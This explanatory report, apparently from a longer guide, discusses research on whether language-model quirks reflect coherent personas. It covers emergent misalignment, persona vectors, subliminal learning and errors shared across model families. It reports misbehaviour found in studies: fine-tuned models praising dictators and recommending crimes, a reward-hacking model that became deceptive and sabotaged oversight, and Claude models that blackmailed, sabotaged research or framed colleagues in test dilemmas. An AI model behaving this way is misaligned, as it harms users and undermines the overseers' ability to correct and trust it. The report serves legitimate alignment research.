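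Fine-tuning can make a model chattier or more agreeable in general, so some controls should be traits of a rival character, such as a cheerful young shop assistant. Others should share the quirk's subject matter without being part of the character it suggests. If the model also starts mentioning kitchens when people ask about train times, the training may have made it favor a topic rather than adopt a personality.

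Investigators who use language models as raters should ask them about one trait at a time. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that a model may judge that a reply breaks a rule when it checks that rule alone, but find no violation when it checks the same rule as part of a longer list. Claude Haiku 5.5 did this with a reply that encouraged a parent to give a ten-year-old melatonin. The models were almost always more lenient with the longer list, and the inconsistency grew with the list's length. A model that rates thirty traits at once might therefore miss relationships that it would notice if it rated each trait separately.

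### Insecure code and malice

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of traits that appear together. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. To exclude gibberish, the researchers counted a reply as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

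The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that Betley and colleagues had preregistered. The lower figure is safer for testing coherence, because hand-picked questions can make a set of traits look more unified than it is. Both figures cover only half of the test, since they don't show whether the model's taste in music or its favourite numbers also changed.

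The most informative comparison is with a model trained on the same vulnerable code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared in that model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that such models still write insecure code at similar rates, so the training had worked. Changing the requests therefore removed most of the broad misbehaviour without removing the coding habit, which fits the persona reading and is hard to explain if insecure code and praise for dictators merely happen to share some weights.

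Two later findings complicate this comparison. When *Inoculation Prompting* gave the "security course" models the instruction "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", they became misaligned a small fraction of the time, although the original model did not. The instruction doesn't ask for malice, and a person who was decent in general but malicious in front of a cybersecurity class would be odd. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly reports that after common remedies for emergent misalignment, such as mixing the insecure code with examples of good conduct, the misbehaviour can survive in contexts that resemble the training data. In one of the study's test formats, the model answers a question about its wishes by filling in a Python template.

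The other difficulty is that the comparison doesn't always give the same result. Nadaf repeated it with Qwen2.5 14B and found 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned replies after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the "educational" version. The expected difference did appear in the first training step, when identical code pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers without the educational framing, but the difference was only about 7% of the push shared by both versions.

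Training on bad advice has broader effects than training on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of incorrect answers produced broad misalignment, while correct answers on the same subjects did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

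These experiments also allow a finer test of coherence, because different training data should imply different characters. Models trained on cartoonishly wrong answers, such as advice never to see a doctor, gave more satirical or absurd replies. Models trained on subtly wrong answers were less likely to recommend anything illegal. Models trained on insecure code tended to talk about control and violations of privacy. A model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks showed no broad misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A joker, a careless adviser and a cheat would plausibly differ in roughly these ways, although the researchers described the patterns after seeing them.

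### Bird names and the nineteenth century

In another study, Betley and colleagues examined what they call weird generalization. One experiment produced the model that learned archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38. Marks and colleagues explain this result in the same way as the malice that appeared after training on insecure code.

The United States had 38 states only from 1876 to 1889, so the model's answer was correct for that period. The answer also distinguishes a 19th-century speaker from a present-day enthusiast for old natural history books, who might use the same bird names but would know that there are 50 states.

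A full test would look for traits expected of someone writing in about 1880, such as treating electric light as a novelty and quoting prices in cents. It would also look for traits of the rival character, the modern enthusiast, such as owning binoculars and complaining about habitat loss. Rudeness and arithmetic mistakes could serve as controls. The investigator should also check whether the answers agree on a date. A model that counts 38 states but names a president from the 1840s would be imitating the past in general, which is a weaker sort of coherence than writing as a person from a particular time.

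### Persona vectors and the toxic persona feature

Behaviour alone can't show whether several traits have one cause inside the model. Two methods look for such a cause directly.

A persona vector is a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a personality trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to find one, starting from nothing more than a description of the trait. Researchers collect the internal numbers, *h*, from replies that show the trait and from replies that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

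v = mean of h with the trait − mean of h without it

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, they add a multiple of it while the model is writing:

h′ = h + α v

A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative α should weaken it. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up caused the corresponding behaviour. Fine-tuning moved models along the same directions as instructions to play a character, which suggests that training on a trait and asking for it have partly the same effect. The "evil" vector also split into smaller features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which people would readily group together.

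The second method works without researchers naming a trait first. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large set, in this case 2.1 million features learned from pretraining text. They compared how active each feature was before and after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad advice, kept the 1,000 that had increased most, and added each one separately to the original model. Ten features had especially strong effects on misalignment.

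The strongest of the ten features is called the toxic persona feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on prompts to play a character without rules. Adding it made the original GPT-4o reply like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one that activates on long passages of deliberately bad advice.

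The ten features have different effects. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, while adding a satire feature did produce factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models matched the pattern of any single feature. Emergent misalignment therefore looks more like a mixture of related characters than a single villainous one.

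Researchers who choose features by reading their descriptions may see what they hope to see. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They studied four open-weight models that gave misaligned replies 17% to 35% of the time after training on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. For each model, they selected about 30 features whose descriptions suggested things like manipulation or refusal. In three of the models, they also tried 50 features picked at random from those that had increased most.

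| Model | Average misalignment, selected features | Average misalignment, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The descriptions were therefore informative, although only 20% of the selected features produced any misalignment. One feature in the fourth model, Gemma 3 27B, produced it in 62% of replies, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. But most of the features that changed during fine-tuning concerned conversation layout, prompt structure or particular tokens, and had no obvious connection to good or bad conduct. The persona features are a meaningful minority of those that changed, and nobody selected the rest for study.

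Nadaf took more care to separate a character from the words it uses. He gave Qwen2.5 14B the same reply twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the same speaker as careful. Because the words were identical, any difference inside the model came from the description of the speaker. The differences pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects, including medicine and programming. About 82% of the shared difference lay outside the directions for writing style, and about 90% lay outside those for topic.

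When Nadaf removed these directions from the model's internal numbers throughout fine-tuning on bad data, misaligned replies fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the original directions to a model without the fine-tuning raised its rate of misaligned replies as high as 45.4%. This is strong evidence that broad misalignment in this model depends on a representation of the speaker that existed before the fine-tuning. The main weakness is that removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow habit it was being trained on, so misaligned replies may have fallen only because the fine-tuning didn't work.

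Marks and colleagues worry that representations a model learned from human text may be easier for people to interpret than those it acquired in post-training. Researchers would then keep finding familiar characters, whether or not those characters explain most of what the model does.

### Preferences that cluster by meaning

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data. If the student also picks up other traits related to those, coherence can't depend on meaningful training text. Zhao and Zhong tested whether this happens in October 2026 by measuring how training on one teacher's output changed a student's preference for every item on a list.

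They recorded the results in a trait-transfer matrix, a table with one row for each teacher's trait and one column for each possible answer. In the colour experiments, the teachers loved 30 different colours, and each student answered ten questions such as "Name your favorite color". An entry is the average change in the natural logarithm of an answer's probability:

SL(teacher's trait, answer) = average over questions of ln(probability after training ÷ probability before)

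An entry of 1 means the answer became about 2.7 times as likely, and an entry of 0 means no change. Entries where the trait and the answer match give the usual measure of subliminal learning. The other entries show what else the student acquired.

Some changes happen whatever the teacher prefers. Before training, blue had 88.5% of the probability that Qwen2.5 7B gave to the 30 colours. Early in training, blue became less likely with 29 of the 30 teachers, and most other colours became more likely. An increase in green's probability therefore matters only if it is larger for teachers with related preferences. Zhao and Zhong corrected for this by subtracting the row and column averages from each entry in the table and adding back the average of the whole table.

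Suppose an emerald-loving teacher raises green by 4 and red by 2, while a scarlet-loving teacher raises green by 1 and red by 5. Both row averages are 3, the column averages are 2.5 for green and 3.5 for red, and the overall average is 3. The corrected entry is 4 − 3 − 2.5 + 3 = 1.5 for emerald and green, and 2 − 3 − 3.5 + 3 = −1.5 for emerald and red. The correction makes the link between related colours easier to see, because all four original entries were positive.

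Zhao and Zhong sorted the colours into hue families, the cities into regions and the animals into natural groups. They then compared the corrected entries within groups with those between groups, leaving out each teacher's own trait. Transfer was stronger within groups in all 30 conditions, which covered five models and training data such as two-digit numbers, chemical symbols and Python code. The size of the difference ranged from 0.031, which corresponds to a 3% difference in how much an answer's probability grew, to 5.84, which corresponds to a factor of more than 300.

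Students often learned a related preference better than the intended one. In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait, and in 56.4% an answer from the same group did. For example, when a teacher preferred vermilion, its student's preference for vermilion rose by only 0.16 compared with a control student, while its preference for red rose by 10.89. An investigator who tested only for vermilion would have concluded that no preference had transferred.

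The content of these quirks is therefore coherent, since the student's new tastes are organised much as a person would organise them. But a person could not have acquired them the same way, because nobody can read a love of reddish colours in a list of numbers. All of Zhao and Zhong's students had the same starting weights as their teachers, so the result may not hold where those weights differ.

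It is less clear that these clusters involve a character. The researchers predicted the matrix best by taking the internal shift caused by "My favorite color is emerald" and adding it directly to the untrained model. The results correlated with the matrix at 0.35 to 0.81, depending on the setting. Measures based on accidental links between particular numbers and colours did much worse, at −0.13 to 0.44. Emerald and green may simply have similar directions inside the model, so pushing it towards one also pushes it partly towards the other.

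Zhao and Zhong also told teacher models to love two colours at once. In 58% of the colour pairs whose internal directions pointed apart, the student favoured one colour more than a control student did and the other less. This happened in 22% of the pairs with similar directions. A person can easily love two very different colours, so interference between directions explains this result better than a character's tastes do.

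### Character training that stays narrow

If a model's good conduct comes from a coherent character, teaching it to behave well in one setting should improve its conduct elsewhere, which would be the reverse of emergent misalignment. Anthropic's researchers have reported cases where this happened and cases where it didn't.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the assistant refused to misbehave, but this only reduced the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%. When the example replies also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such data to about 1%.

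Training on quite different conversations, in which a user faces a moral dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour, while training on the near copies of the test did not improve held-out audits. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though none of this text was about blackmail.

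That resembles the formation of a character, and it is the sort of spread we would expect on the persona reading, but it happened only with some training data. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the report by Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that demonstrations of good behaviour often fail to spread. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on similar dilemmas, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

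They also found signs that the model had not fully adopted the intended character. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Experimental models trained on the documents answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and the gap persisted in Opus 4.5. A plausible explanation on the persona reading is that the name selects the character, and the model falls back on the AIs of science fiction when the name changes. But then the model contains several characters, and knowing one of them is not enough to predict how it will behave.

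If a quirk barely spreads to other behavior, it may have no character behind it, or the training may have been too weak or too uniform to change the model's character. A human-like quirk can also be narrow, since people behave differently at work and at home. The investigator can reduce this ambiguity by training the same model, with a similar amount of data, on a trait that is known to spread. If related traits appear with that trait but not with the quirk, weak training is a less likely explanation.

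### Contradictions within one reply

Coherence can also fail within a single reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 first denied and then confirmed that 3 + 5 equals 8, even though it had already concluded in its private reasoning that the sum was correct. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic, and cite similar reversals in models from several developers.

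They concede that characters don't usually behave this way, since people seldom reverse themselves over a simple sum without prompting. Their best guess is that the model resembles an actor with inconsistent stage directions. It predicts that the Assistant will be knowledgeable, but also that the Assistant will say "No" to questions that look like tricks, and it fails to combine the two.

An investigator could test this guess. If the bias comes from suspicion of a trick, it should weaken when the question comes from a child's homework sheet and grow when the user mentions riddles. If the model has just learned to open with "No", neither change should matter much, but asking it to reply "correct" or "incorrect" should make the contradiction disappear. The second pattern would resemble the pull towards "no" that Huang found in moral questions, which depended much more on the word than on the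 verdict.

### What coherence is evidence of

A model with alien aims could still pass this test. Suppose post-training gave the cooking assistant a drive to get high ratings, and the people who rated its replies liked warmth. It might learn to tell grandmother stories, ask whether the user has eaten and recommend kneading by hand, because each raised its scores. The traits would fit together because the raters had a coherent taste. To distinguish this drive from a sentimental character, the investigator has to find a case where the two lead to different behaviour. The investigator could tell the model that an automatic program will score its replies for brevity alone. A model with a sentimental character might shorten its stories but should keep its opinions about kneading, while a model driven by ratings would have no reason to keep either.

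The colour experiments suggest that similarity of meaning can also produce coherence without a character. The useful traits to test are therefore those that belong to the same person but are mostly unrelated as topics. Archaic bird names and the number of states, for example, are connected only by a person living at a certain time. Emerald and green are a poor pair because they are already close in meaning.

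Nadaf's experiments test a related alternative, that broad misbehaviour is a by-product of training because the weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too. If so, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects should dilute the effect. If the model is instead inferring what kind of author would write such data, bad data in four subjects should be stronger evidence than bad data in one. Spreading the data increased broad misalignment, by more than merging separately trained weight changes could explain. This favours the explanation that the model infers something about the author, at least in this one model.

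The meaning of the training text still doesn't fully explain the misalignment. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably produce misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The persona reading can explain this difference, because a villainous reply in the Assistant's place is much stronger evidence about the Assistant's character than a story about a villain. But Vetter and colleagues also say the phrasing of model-written text might contribute, and phrasing should not matter to a person reading for character.

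The raters are another weak point, because people are good at inventing a character to fit a result they have already seen. The lists therefore have to come before the measurements. For example, Vetter and colleagues cite a finding that emergent misalignment can follow from training on purely aesthetic preferences. Few raters would have predicted malice from someone's taste in art, but after seeing the result many could describe a jaded contrarian who has both.

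The investigator can also measure this problem directly by showing raters five sets of changed traits, one from the model with the quirk and four assembled at random from unrelated models, and asking which set belongs to a single character. If raters pick the real set no more than 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, their impression that it is coherent isn't evidence that it is. The investigator can also ask them to name a character for each random set. If they do so easily, a good name for the real set isn't evidence of coherence either.

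Even a well-run test usually gives modest evidence. Suppose the investigator thinks a coherent result has a probability of 80% under the persona reading and 50% under the alien reading, since an alien drive may also work through human concepts. A coherent result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, which moves even odds to about 62% for the persona reading. An incoherent result has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which moves them to about 29%. The incoherent result is stronger evidence, but only if the investigator has shown that the model can express the expected traits and that the training was strong enough to change them.

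## Testing whether the quirk appears in other model families

An investigator can also check whether models from other developers have the quirk. If they don't, it probably came from something particular to one model family, such as its tokenizer or its developer's example replies. If models with different developers, tokenizers and architectures all have the quirk, it probably has a cause they share.

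Model families share four likely causes of quirks. Nearly all language models learn from human text, and much of it is the same text. Many also learn from text that other models wrote, either because developers chose it or because it was on the web. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token. Most are transformers, networks in which the calculation for each token can draw directly on every earlier token.

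A quirk that recurs across model families favours the persona reading if human text caused it, and the alien reading if the prediction objective or the network type did. Copying between models can spread either kind of quirk. Recurrence alone is therefore weak evidence. If an investigator expects recurrence with a probability of 70% under the persona reading and 60% under the alien reading, the likelihood ratio is only 0.7 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.2.

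### Combining recurrence with human data

Recurrence becomes more informative when the investigator also knows whether people behave the same way. The two questions give four combinations.

| | People do it too | People don't do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Many model families do it** | Solving a grid puzzle with a rule about the wrong feature | Giving nearly the same answers as other respondents to creative questions |
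| **One family does it** | Presenting itself as a Catholic American woman | Repeating the string " davidjl" as "jndl" |

LeGris and colleagues found the puzzle errors in people and in two models, Qwen3.5 27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, although order affected the models less strongly and less consistently. The similarity could come from human text or from the puzzles themselves, since any solver that works from a few examples may pick the wrong feature. Mistral 7B, unlike Llama 3.1 8B, usually adopted the character of the Catholic woman after the same training. The misread string is GPT-4's glitch token.

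The most important case for this dispute is a behaviour that many model families share and people lack. Neither imitation of people nor an accident in one model can easily explain it. It may come from the way developers train all these models, which would support the alien reading. But the models may also have copied it from one influential chatbot, or they may all be playing the same non-human character, the AI assistant. That last explanation is a version of the persona reading.

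The result also depends on how broadly the investigator describes the quirk. Only models with a token for " davidjl" can misread that token, but all ten models in the *GlitchPatch* study had glitch tokens. The investigator should choose the description before testing other families.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both had missed. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a public leaderboard, and the average pair agreed on 60% of the questions both missed. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

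Having the same developer raised agreement between two models by only 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more than developer on HELM, where expected agreement was 13.5 points higher for two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy than for two average models.

Some model families that seem separate may be related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. An investigator should not count such a pair as two independent cases.

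Random choice is also a weak baseline. Exam writers design wrong options to tempt people, so two students who miss a question will often choose the same wrong one. Without human answers to these questions, we can't tell whether people share the models' errors.

Models may also agree because they favour the same position in a list of options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for this by comparing the observed overlap with the overlap after shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions. The sample of 46 questions was too small to establish much. On one question, all four models chose D, but the answer key listed B. If the key is wrong, models that answered correctly will appear to share an error.

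Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. They compared each of 130 models only with models from other developers. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Newer models also tend to make mistakes on the same items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two replies was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different developer, were right 91% to 93% of the time. Yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The correlation was 0.42 for three Gemini models on the same items, and only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones.

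The leading models share errors mainly with other leading models, whoever made them. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause. Adjusting for difficulty, measured by how the small models did, barely changed the correlation. Wrong reference answers could still inflate it. These judges disagreed with the reference answers on only 7% to 9% of items, so even a few wrong ones would account for a noticeable share of the disagreements.

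Their study also shows why three families with a quirk may not amount to three independent confirmations. They estimate the effective number of independent judges from the number of judges, *n*, and the average correlation between their errors, ρ:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) ρ)

For the three leading models, this gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The figure applies to errors on this task, not to quirks in general, but an investigator who finds a quirk in three flagship assistants should be similarly cautious.

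Models also share errors on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites earlier research that typically found 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The tendency to make similar errors therefore seems common to models and much weaker in people. But these correlations depend heavily on the choice of questions and the style of forecasting. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% every time would always miss by the same amount in the same direction, even if they were otherwise unalike. A fair comparison would require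 people to forecast the same events as the models.

### Similar answers to open questions

Multiple-choice questions limit how much models can differ, so researchers have also compared answers to open-ended prompts. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then compared the lists, with a score close to 1 meaning that two answers say similar things. The average similarity between different models' answers to the same prompt ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some identical phrases when describing a phone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources or training on synthetic text as possible causes.

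Pairs of answers to different prompts had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but that is a poor baseline because any two sensible answers to the same question will have a lot in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the models, looking at pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 under one method of generating answers. Some convergence therefore remains, but the 61% comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it is weak evidence of similarity between families.

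The best-known example in the original study is the metaphor "time is a river". In a new experiment with 15 models from three developers, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5% of the answers. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

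Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared 102 people with seven models from seven developers on three creativity tests. In one test, respondents listed unusual uses for objects such as a fork or a book. The researchers measured how much answers from different respondents differed in meaning, with 0 indicating no difference.

| Test | Average distance between people | Average distance between models |
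|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for an object | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Chain of associated words | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.819 | 0.665 |

Individual models were about as original as individual people, so the difference was in how much the answers varied across respondents. Some of this difference came from the form of the answers. With only one-word answers in the first test, the distances were 0.850 for people and 0.708 for models. Human data collected before chatbots were widespread gave broadly similar results, so participants secretly using chatbots are unlikely to explain the gap.

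In a version with more objects, five models from the Llama family were hardly more alike than the seven unrelated ones (0.441 against 0.445). The cause of the similar answers therefore seems to act about as strongly across developers as within one family.

This is the clearest example here of a behaviour that language models share and people lack, but it doesn't settle which reading is right. Each model was told "You are a helpful assistant". If all seven played much the same assistant, the study compared 102 different people with seven performances of one character, and we would expect little variety under the persona reading. An investigator could test this by giving each model a different character, with its own age, job and history, and checking whether the models' responses vary nearly as much as people's.

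Two existing experiments test this only partly, because both gave every model the same new character. Wenger and Kenett raised the distance between models from 0.459 to 0.576 by demanding bold and original answers, which closed less than half the gap. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, which made the wording and meaning of the metaphors much more varied but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

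### Separating the possible causes

Copying between models is the easiest cause to test for. A model trained only on text from before 2022 can't have learned a quirk from ChatGPT or its successors, so if it has the quirk, the quirk can arise without copying from them. If the model lacks the quirk, the investigator still has to rule out lack of ability, because older models are usually small and weak. A small recent model is a fairer comparison than a current flagship.

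The copying would probably involve text that people can recognise as related to the quirk, because hidden signals in number sequences pass only weakly between model families.

Suppose assistants from five developers all tell grandmother stories when they discuss sourdough. An investigator could train two small models of the same design, one on food writing from before 2020 and the other on food writing from 2026, then fine-tune both on the same plain recipes. If only the second model tells the stories, it may have copied them from chatbot text, or human food writers may have become more sentimental. A third model, trained on the 2026 text without its machine-written pages, would help distinguish these explanations if the investigator can identify those pages.

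To test whether a quirk depends on the network type, the investigator needs models that aren't transformers, such as Mamba and RWKV, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. Goel and colleagues compared a Falcon3 model built on Mamba with a Falcon3 transformer and with Llama 3.1 8B. Their similarity measure extends error consistency, the measure used earlier to compare models with people, by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using each model's full probabilities. Independent models of the same accuracy would score 0, and the maximum score is 1.

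| Pair | Base models | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |

For example, suppose two models each assign the right answer an average probability of 50% on questions with ten options. They would agree by chance on the right answer 25% of the time and on the same wrong answer 2.8% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 9), or 27.8% in total. If they actually agree 40% of the time, the score is (0.40 − 0.278) ÷ (1 − 0.278) = 0.17.

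In every pair, the models were more similar after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. The increase was largest between the two transformers from different developers. Goel and colleagues suggest that this is because developers use similar instruction data. The network type may also matter, since Llama was less similar to the Mamba model than to the Falcon transformer. But one Mamba model isn't enough to establish this, and the models also differ in ways other than network type.

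Training the models on the same text removes many of those differences. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained small transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text in the same order, with the same tokenizer and six random seeds for each design. The text was OpenWebText, collected in 2019, so it contained no modern chatbot conversations. From the 80th training step onwards, the probabilities that any two models gave to words in new sentences had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when the designs differed.

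The models also changed in the same order during training. Their predictions first tracked how common each word was, then how often it followed the previous word, then longer and longer sequences. Across these and other models, three simple measures explained up to 98% of the variation in word probabilities: a word's frequency, how often it follows the preceding words, and how close its meaning is to the context.

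This kind of similarity therefore doesn't require transformers or chatbot text. Human text and the prediction objective are still possible causes, but the experiment can't separate their effects because every model was trained with both. Some correlation is also expected, since any two good predictors of English will agree that some words are more likely than others. These models had fewer than 200 million weights and no post-training, so we can't tell from them whether most assistant quirks would recur in other model families.

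To test whether the prediction objective causes the quirk, an investigator would have to train a model on the same text with a different task, such as filling in missing words. Models trained this way are less suited to conversation, so a conversational quirk is harder to measure in them.

### Two results from computer vision

Research on image recognition shows that networks can share an alien behaviour without one having learned it from another. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people don't notice, yet a network misclassifies it. Separately trained networks often misclassify the same altered image.

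Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed as an explanation that ordinary photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that help predict what a photograph shows. To test this, they altered photographs so that a network would classify, for example, a dog as a cat, and then labelled them as cats. To a person, the labels looked wrong. Yet a new network trained on these photographs did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so the invisible changes must have contained useful information about cats. Separate networks would tend to learn the same patterns because doing so improves their accuracy.

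Later work questioned how general this finding is. Ilyas and colleagues themselves noted that another researcher had built adversarial examples that don't use such patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the patterns were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. It concludes that they are not real features, so they may be useful for labelling images but not for much else.

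Other unhuman behaviours in vision are specific to a single network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image did. The network then treated the two as equivalent. When they matched activations at a late stage of the network, the result often still looked like noise, and people choosing among 16 categories did little better than guessing. Speech networks gave similar results.

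Other networks also often failed to recognise these images. When they recognised a given network's images more often, people usually did too. Feather and colleagues concluded that each network ignores some differences that the task doesn't require it to ignore, and that these differences vary between networks. *MAME*, a later method, uses people's perceptual judgements to guide the search for such images.

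These results suggest when an unhuman quirk will recur. The patterns in the first study improve accuracy, so training pushes every network towards them. The noise-like images exploit differences that a network can ignore without losing accuracy, so different networks can end up ignoring different ones. If language models work similarly, quirks that help with prediction or earn reward should appear in many families, while quirks that training neither rewards nor punishes should vary between families. GPT-4's response to " davidjl" fits the second case, because the model had hardly any training on that token.

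### A model trained on an alien civilization's text

The most extreme controlled corpus would contain no human writing. The forum commenter imagined such a case, betting that a model trained on an alien civilization's text would resemble our models more than our models resemble us. If that is right, the training method matters more than who wrote the text.

The commenter also argued that much of the text would have the same content, because chemistry and mathematics are the same everywhere. Some human-like behaviour is also unsurprising in any system that handles human language and does something people find useful. The commenter who replied suggested that the two models might also both get stuck repeating a phrase, as base models sometimes do.

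But that second commenter thought that most behaviour comes from the data. A network can memorise random labels, but it then learns nothing that works on new examples. The same network learns a useful classifier from real labels, so its design doesn't determine what it computes. A model learns even universal facts from text, and it reasons in the language of that text. Developers can also train a model using another model's judgements of its replies, which would be hard to explain if models had learned nothing about human judgement. And a model that can act can do what it predicts a person would choose to do.

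Nobody can settle the bet as stated, because the answer depends on how much weight each behaviour gets. But for a single quirk, we can use the thought experiment to ask a clear question, whether the quirk would still appear if the model were trained on completely different text. Endless repetition might, but a human-like answer to a moral dilemma probably would not.

An investigator can try a small version of this test by training two copies of the same network, one on ordinary prose and the other on text with almost no human character, such as automated weather bulletins. If both models get stuck repeating themselves, human writing isn't necessary for that quirk. The method can't test the grandmother stories, because weather bulletins don't mention grandmothers.

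## Tracing the quirk to a stage of training

If only one developer's models have a quirk, something in that developer's training probably caused it. An investigator can look for the cause by tracing the quirk back to the point in training where it appeared or became common. This test addresses the route question directly, but it needs checkpoints, training examples and reward scores, which usually only the developer has.

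### Following a quirk through the checkpoints

The investigator gives the base model and every later checkpoint the same prompts, all formatted as conversations, because a difference in format could be mistaken for an effect of training.

Suppose the cooking assistant's developer runs this test on the grandmother stories.

| Checkpoint | Sourdough replies that mention a grandmother's kitchen |
|---|---|
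| Base model | 0.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 4% |
| After preference tuning | 5% |
| Halfway through reinforcement learning | 9% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 12% |

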